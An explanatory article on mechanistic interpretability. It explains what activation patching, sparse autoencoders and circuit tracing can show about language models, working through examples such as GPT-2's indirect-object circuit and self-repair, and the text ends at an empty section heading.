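# Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and activation patching: what each can and cannot reveal about a neural network

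## What the tools examine and the four kinds of claim they can support

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and try to work out the procedure the network follows. Much of the work concerns language models, and three of the main tools are activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing.

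The field exists because nobody writes down the procedures a neural network follows. Developers design a training process, which produces the network's abilities by adjusting a very large set of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms their training has produced.

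### From a prompt to an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku is a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The description of transformers below comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

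The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention part and then an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") part. Leaving aside some rescaling, if $x_i$ is the residual stream on its way into layer $i$, it comes out as

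$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads have added their outputs. Layers only ever add. (A layer can still delete something, by adding its negative.) So the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every head and every MLP layer along the way, and a researcher can ask how much any one of them put in.

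Attention heads move information between positions. The model needs them to complete this prompt because it predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token, "is", whose starting vector contains no information about Dallas. A head assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. Its output at position $i$ is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much each position contributes, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads and how it writes the result into the stream.

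MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector at "is" into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Here "Austin" had the highest logit.

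An activation is any number that the network computes internally while processing an input. Unlike the learned weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

### Why readable numbers are not enough

Anyone who runs an open model can print all of its activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so a ten-token prompt yields about 370,000 neuron activations. These numbers are hard to interpret mainly because they have no labels showing what each one represents.

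The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that if you rotated the whole stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So it makes little sense to ask what the 412th number stands for. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, though they still seem easier to interpret than residual stream coordinates because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The review article *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

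The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes some interference between features, which is tolerable if only a few are active at once. Researchers still disagree about how far real models do this.

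The field has no settled definition of "feature". Broadly, a feature is a unit of meaning or computation that the network itself uses, whether or not it matches an individual neuron. The same review defines features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, or alternatively as what a network would assign to single neurons if it had enough of them. These definitions may not describe the same things, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion remains fuzzy. Under any definition, the claim that a tool has found a feature is a hypothesis.

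A latent is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder or of a related tool, the transcoder, whatever that unit turns out to mean. A researcher may label a latent "Texas" after reading the texts that activate it, without having shown that the model has a Texas feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, however, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call their latents "features" because they think the word better captures the role these units play in a computation.

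A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The components may be attention heads, neurons or latents.

Even after identifying the right units, a person might not guess the procedure the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). It used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding the numbers and carrying, as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

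### Four claims about one prompt

Suppose a researcher suspects that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. That could mean any of the following, in increasing order of strength:

1. Presence: some activation contains the information "Texas".
2. Use: the model's answer depends on that information.
3. Steps: the model gets Texas from Dallas, and then combines Texas with "capital" to get Austin.
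4. Nothing else: no other route matters for the answer.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate information a network represents from information it uses, and whether a component matters from what role it plays. Researchers can easily slide from one claim to the next without noticing. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. They coded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures loose wording, not false results.

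#### Presence

To show that information is present in a network's activations, a researcher records the activations for many prompts about cities and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each city's state from the activations alone. If the probe does well on prompts it was not trained on, and better than a control, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can decode.

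That is weak evidence about how the model answers. An activation at "Dallas" probably carries all sorts of facts about Dallas, whether or not the question calls for them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked at questions of the same two-step shape, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied an activation from the end of the first step into a separate prompt, one that leads the model to describe whatever it receives, and checked whether the model named John Lennon. In Meta's LLaMA 3 8B the middle fact turned up for 46% of the questions the model answered correctly. It also turned up for 46% of the questions the model got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. In five other models the gap ran from 15 points in the expected direction to 3 points in the opposite one. So finding Lennon in there is a poor guide to whether the model will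 arrive at Yoko Ono. (Timing may matter more. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, Lennon first appeared around layer 12 on average, against layer 9 in its successes.)

#### Use

Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention that changes the information and tests whether the answer changes with it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues argued this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions needed it. The result has held up in quite different networks, including the one in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which solves Sudokus, mazes and abstract puzzles. Probes could read many task variables from that network's activations, but removing the directions the probes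 had found had little effect, or about as much as removing random ones.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when a probe reads the relevant information from them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches containing the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in the activations of those patches from another image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, but the same swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. Presumably those middle-layer activations held some information about the count in a form the probe could not pick up, so a probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

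Lindsey and colleagues have evidence of use for the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the latents they had labelled "Texas" and activated a group they had labelled "California", which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention. This is a reason for some caution, because a strong enough intervention may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would.

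#### Steps

The Sacramento result does not by itself show that the model combines Texas with "capital", because the California latents might push towards "Sacramento" whatever the question is. One way to test this would be to make the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the model combines the state with what the prompt asks for, the answer should become Los Angeles.

A claim about steps needs predictions about what happens between input and output, including what should not change. Lindsey and colleagues tested some of these predictions. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but left a group labelled "say a capital" largely unchanged, while suppressing the "capital" latents did the reverse. These results fit two separate paths that lead to "Austin", and they are much better evidence for the steps than the change of answer alone.

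Longer questions may not work the same way. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded activations on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at about layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate fact became readable at the subject token, between layers 5 and 6. A model working strictly one step at a time should not produce that order. Decoding from such early layers is noisy, but the pattern remained after filtering. It did not appear on two-step questions, so it is not evidence against the Dallas account, but it shows that finding every intermediate fact somewhere in the network does not establish the order of the steps.

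#### Nothing else

This last claim appears to be false for the Dallas prompt, where Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route coexists with a "shortcut". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives a practical test, which is that a shortcut is possible when the model can answer from only part of the question. If "the capital of Dallas is" yields Austin, the model may not need to work out the state.

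Two tests can help establish that a proposed circuit is the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. One is to neutralise everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The other is to remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explain why the first test is not enough. If a network has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, each passes the first test alone, but an account that mentions only one misses half the mechanism. Something similar happened in their study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they disabled all the attention heads that normally copy the name to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by just 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore also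 required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should keep behaving alike whichever parts of the circuit are disabled. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially, so they could only test a sample.

Passing both tests also does not show that a circuit is the only one that can perform the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits for this same task, with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each scored 100% with every other connection set to zero. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network scored about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. The two circuits share only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections they contain between them. A search this powerful may produce working circuits that the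 intact model does not rely on, but Chen and colleagues think the redundancy is part of the model's normal operation.

### Which tool goes with which claim

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output, which tests whether the model uses the information that was replaced. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active latents out of a large dictionary. Researchers use it to find what information is present in the activation, and unlike with a probe, they don't have to choose a concept such as "Texas" beforehand. Circuit tracing is used to find the steps of a computation. Researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder latents and draw a graph of which latents contributed to which others on a single prompt. The graph describes this substitute model,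 and Ameisen and colleagues warn that its mechanisms may differ from the original model's even when the outputs match exactly. None of the three tools is designed to show that nothing else matters. Researchers come closest by patching or disabling everything outside a proposed circuit, as in the GPT-2 studies.

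## Activation patching: copying internal states from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a difference between two prompts affects a model's answer through one particular place in the network.

### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model followed by a measurement:

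1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. The model should answer "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", where the answer should be "Rome". The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value stored in step 1. The model computes everything after that point from the altered value.
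4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for other components, such as every attention head in the model. A component can be as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or as small as one neuron.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers convert it into a recovery score:

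$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the lost logit difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a negative recovery means it pushed the answer further towards "Rome".

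A high score can still be uninformative. For example, patching the entire residual stream at the last token, after the last layer, always gives a score of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone.

The corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence finds those that process the language. Ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average, is less specific because it removes whatever the component was contributing. A drop in performance might therefore only mean that the model has lost the information that the sentence is in English.

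### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above, called denoising, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse, called noising, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer gets worse. The two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates, where 1 stands for a component's clean state and 0 for its corrupted state. If component C acts as an AND gate, it needs clean outputs from both A and B to produce the right answer. If it acts as an OR gate, it needs only one.

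| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, answer lost |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1, answer restored | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |

Someone who only restores activations will conclude that A does not matter in an AND gate, and someone who only damages them will conclude the same for an OR gate. In real transformers, a later head that needs an earlier head's output behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate.

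Restoring is said to test whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and damaging to test whether it is necessary. But "sufficient" is easy to misread, because a restored value can depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize". Restoring the head's output does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. The head is still essential, because the neuron's stored value depends on the head having copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Damaging each component in turn would have identified both.

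### How much the set-up matters

Zhang and Nanda found that researchers using activation patching to study the same behaviour would often identify different components if they corrupted the prompt differently or chose another metric.

Two common ways to corrupt a prompt are adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens and swapping those tokens for similar ones, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise in 2022 to argue that GPT models recall facts mainly in their early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly peaked when they swapped tokens. The largest effect with noise was two to five times the largest with swapping, depending on how many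 neighbouring layers they restored at once.

Restoring several layers at once also makes peaks in the results more pronounced. In Meng and colleagues' original set-up, patching a block of layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the one Zhang and Nanda got by patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. A peak of this kind is therefore an effect of the whole block and may not be due to any single layer in it.

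On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping, not noise, gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, but they suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never reach on ordinary text. Their evidence comes from prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink, in which "John" appears twice and GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output give an average weight of 0.58 to "Mary". When the researchers swapped the second "John" for "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, these heads worked as before with the names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their weight between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct them then recovered only about half of the logit difference (0.49), compared with all of it (1.04)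 after a swap. I think this is a good reason to prefer swapping where a suitable swap exists, as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

The choice of metric can also cause patching to miss components. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name in these prompts. After the swap, the average probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet the researchers' threshold for detection. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and the researchers detected both heads when they used it.

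The logit difference can also mislead, because the model usually favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run. A patch that merely breaks the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric the most, but advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

### From one patch to a circuit

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it. If patching head A affects the answer, A might write to the output directly, or it might feed head B, which writes to the output. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of GPT-2 small. It tests a single connection, from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver (the input of a later head, or the final residual stream):

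1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, storing the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and every other attention head held at its original output. Record what would arrive at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

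Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues used this to work out how GPT-2 small performs "indirect object identification", the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and made the second prompt by replacing the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated. Across 100,000 of the original sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of them.

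They started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had just found. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

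| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
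| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over, in varying ways, when the name movers are disabled |

Path patching showed how the heads were connected, but Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to work out what each head did. To check that name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which tokens the output favoured. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

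They also asked what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid: the word "John", or the place where "John" first appeared. They built sentences in which one of these signals was reversed and the other was not, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences. The results fit a simple sum:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. (For a random name, $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0.) So position matters more than the word itself. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, which means that the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is much more specific than knowing that the S-inhibition heads matter.

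Ordinary patching would have missed parts of this circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John" and patched whole heads, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues let run normally. Disabling any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but disabling all of them except the first made the model prefer the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit does not describe.

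### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging how well their proposed circuit accounted for the model's behavior, and later work has largely adopted them. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average over the three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** asks whether $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. (This is a narrower use of the word than in much of the field, where a faithful explanation has to describe the mechanism the model uses. Here only the outputs need to agree.)

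**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. It was small when they chose $K$ at random, and when they removed a whole class of heads. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, they reached a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

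**Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing one head may have no effect if others duplicate it, so the test allows the researcher to remove some of the others beforehand. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head passed in the sense that it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is not a demanding standard. Several of the backup heads only just cleared it.

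A smaller circuit, tested for comparison, shows most clearly why completeness matters. It had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, making it more faithful than the larger circuit. But its incompleteness was much easier to show, because testing random subsets of its heads was enough. Negative heads make it easy to mistake an incomplete circuit for a good one, because leaving them out raises the logit difference and can hide the absence of heads that help.

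### Searching faster

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and patching every component can be impossible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching needs a separate run for each.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a faster substitute, estimates all of these effects together. Let $L$ be the metric and $a$ the activation of a component. The estimated effect of replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one is

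$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient on the right measures how $L$ responds to a tiny change in the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate is constant between the two values. One backward pass, the computation also used to obtain gradients in training, gives the gradient for every component at once. So the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are.

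The assumption fails when the network's response is nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues describe an attention head that already gives almost all of its weight to one token. A tiny change in the head's input barely changes that weight, so the gradient is close to zero, but swapping in the corrupted input might change the weight a lot. The estimate then misses an important component. It can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in estimating either effect can be larger than the difference between them. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to expose cancellations. They recommend using the estimates to shortlist components, then patching those components exactly. Exact patching removes false positives from the shortlist but cannot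 recover components the estimates missed.

The size of the errors depends heavily on the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026; a different Zhang and a different Wang) compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each combination, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15–22% for indirect objects and 42–69% for factual recall. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous token head, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, low enough to be left out of a 26-head circuit.

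Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curved response of the layers after the patched component. They correct for it with a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves to its patched value. Splitting this change in activation into five steps and correcting at each one cut the error for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. For factual recall in Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, the error fell only from 61% to 57%. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error of the estimates, and shift the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly.

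The search for a circuit can also be automated. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph of connected heads and MLP layers. Working back from the output to the input, ACDC replaces the clean activation passing along each connection with the corrupted one and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the remaining graph's predictions and the full model's. KL divergence compares whole probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If the increase is less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection.

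On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. It does less well elsewhere, tending to miss the negative name movers unless the threshold is very small, and its results change a good deal with the choice of metric and corruption. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did badly with corrupted activations, which the usual advice favors.

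Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced this search with a single ranking. They used attribution patching to estimate the effect of every connection and kept the highest-scoring ones. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched the hand-made ones better than ACDC's did, with a small fraction of the computation. This is odd, because the estimates agreed only weakly with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) on the one task where they compared the two. Perhaps a rough ranking is enough to separate a few important connections from thousands of unimportant ones. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as both groups acknowledge, so a closer match to them is not necessarily a better account of the model.

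Another option is to learn the circuit by gradient descent. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) give each neuron an adjustable setting between its normal activation and a neutral value. They then optimize all the settings together to preserve the model's output while leaving as few neurons as possible at their normal activations. On four small transformers with known programs, this recovered every neuron in the circuit. The procedure rewards faithfulness and minimality but not completeness, so it favors dropping one of two redundant mechanisms.

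### What a clean result supports

Suppose a patch has a large effect, the effect persists under a different metric, and the two prompts differ in only one respect. The result then supports the claim that, on these prompts, the difference affects the output through the patched component.

Patching results can fail to cover even close variants of the prompts tested. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that GPT-2 small would struggle if both names appeared twice, and tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of "John" did not raise the error rate. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The original sentences mentioned "Mary" only once, so the patching experiments had given no information about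 this behavior.

Activation patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. A component that responds to any political leader, or one that makes the answer a country, has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has little effect even if the model needs it to answer.

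Patching shows that, in sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates, replacing the two names (one of which is repeated) with three unrelated names weakens GPT-2 small's preference for the right answer, partly by changing what head 9.9 writes at the last token. The evidence that the head does this by copying names comes from the attention weights and the copying test, not from patching.

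## What patching results leave undecided

A researcher can measure a patch's effect accurately and still draw a false conclusion about how the network works, because the patch changes the network and the researcher usually wants to know what the network does without it.

### Compensation for a missing component

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that a layer can matter even when removing it barely affects the answer. The researchers studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured the direct effect, meaning how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They compared this with how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller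 than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

The reason was that later layers had changed their outputs. In one example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the top answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less than usual. These changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

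This is called self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are an earlier example. Wang and colleagues suspected that those heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout.

Self-repair varies too much for researchers to correct for it by assuming that it always restores a fixed share, such as 70%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount for a single head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it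 exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or MLP layers. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. For example, if the head supplies 0.5 of the right answer's logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7. The logit then falls by about 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

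One remedy is to remove the components that seem responsible for the behavior and then measure the rest again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tried this on the heads that complete "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this ranking put the backup head higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model.

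A researcher has to name the primary heads before using the method, and its results are weaker elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four types of head, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

#### Reserves or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components are already active before anything is removed, although the term "backup" suggests they do little until then. They also argue that many of these components oppose the signal they seem to replace. If a component always subtracts part of an earlier signal, removing that signal also removes the subtraction, so the component appears to compensate for the loss.

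Deleting a signal cannot separate the two accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the values they take on a matching statement with the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). At each setting they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict. A reserve should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. Instead, the contribution followed a straight line:

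$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the unit works against the signal even in the intact model. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at settings between them fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 across models).

The researchers chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. The main experiments cover only one task, but seven of the ten GPT-2 heads the researchers could test on the "Mary and John" task followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

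Layers seem to oppose each other in a similar way even when nothing is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (unrelated directions would have a similarity near zero). When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

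On either account, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is irrelevant. The two accounts differ about the intact model, where a reserve would contribute little and a counterweight would push against the answer.

### Effects that do not add up

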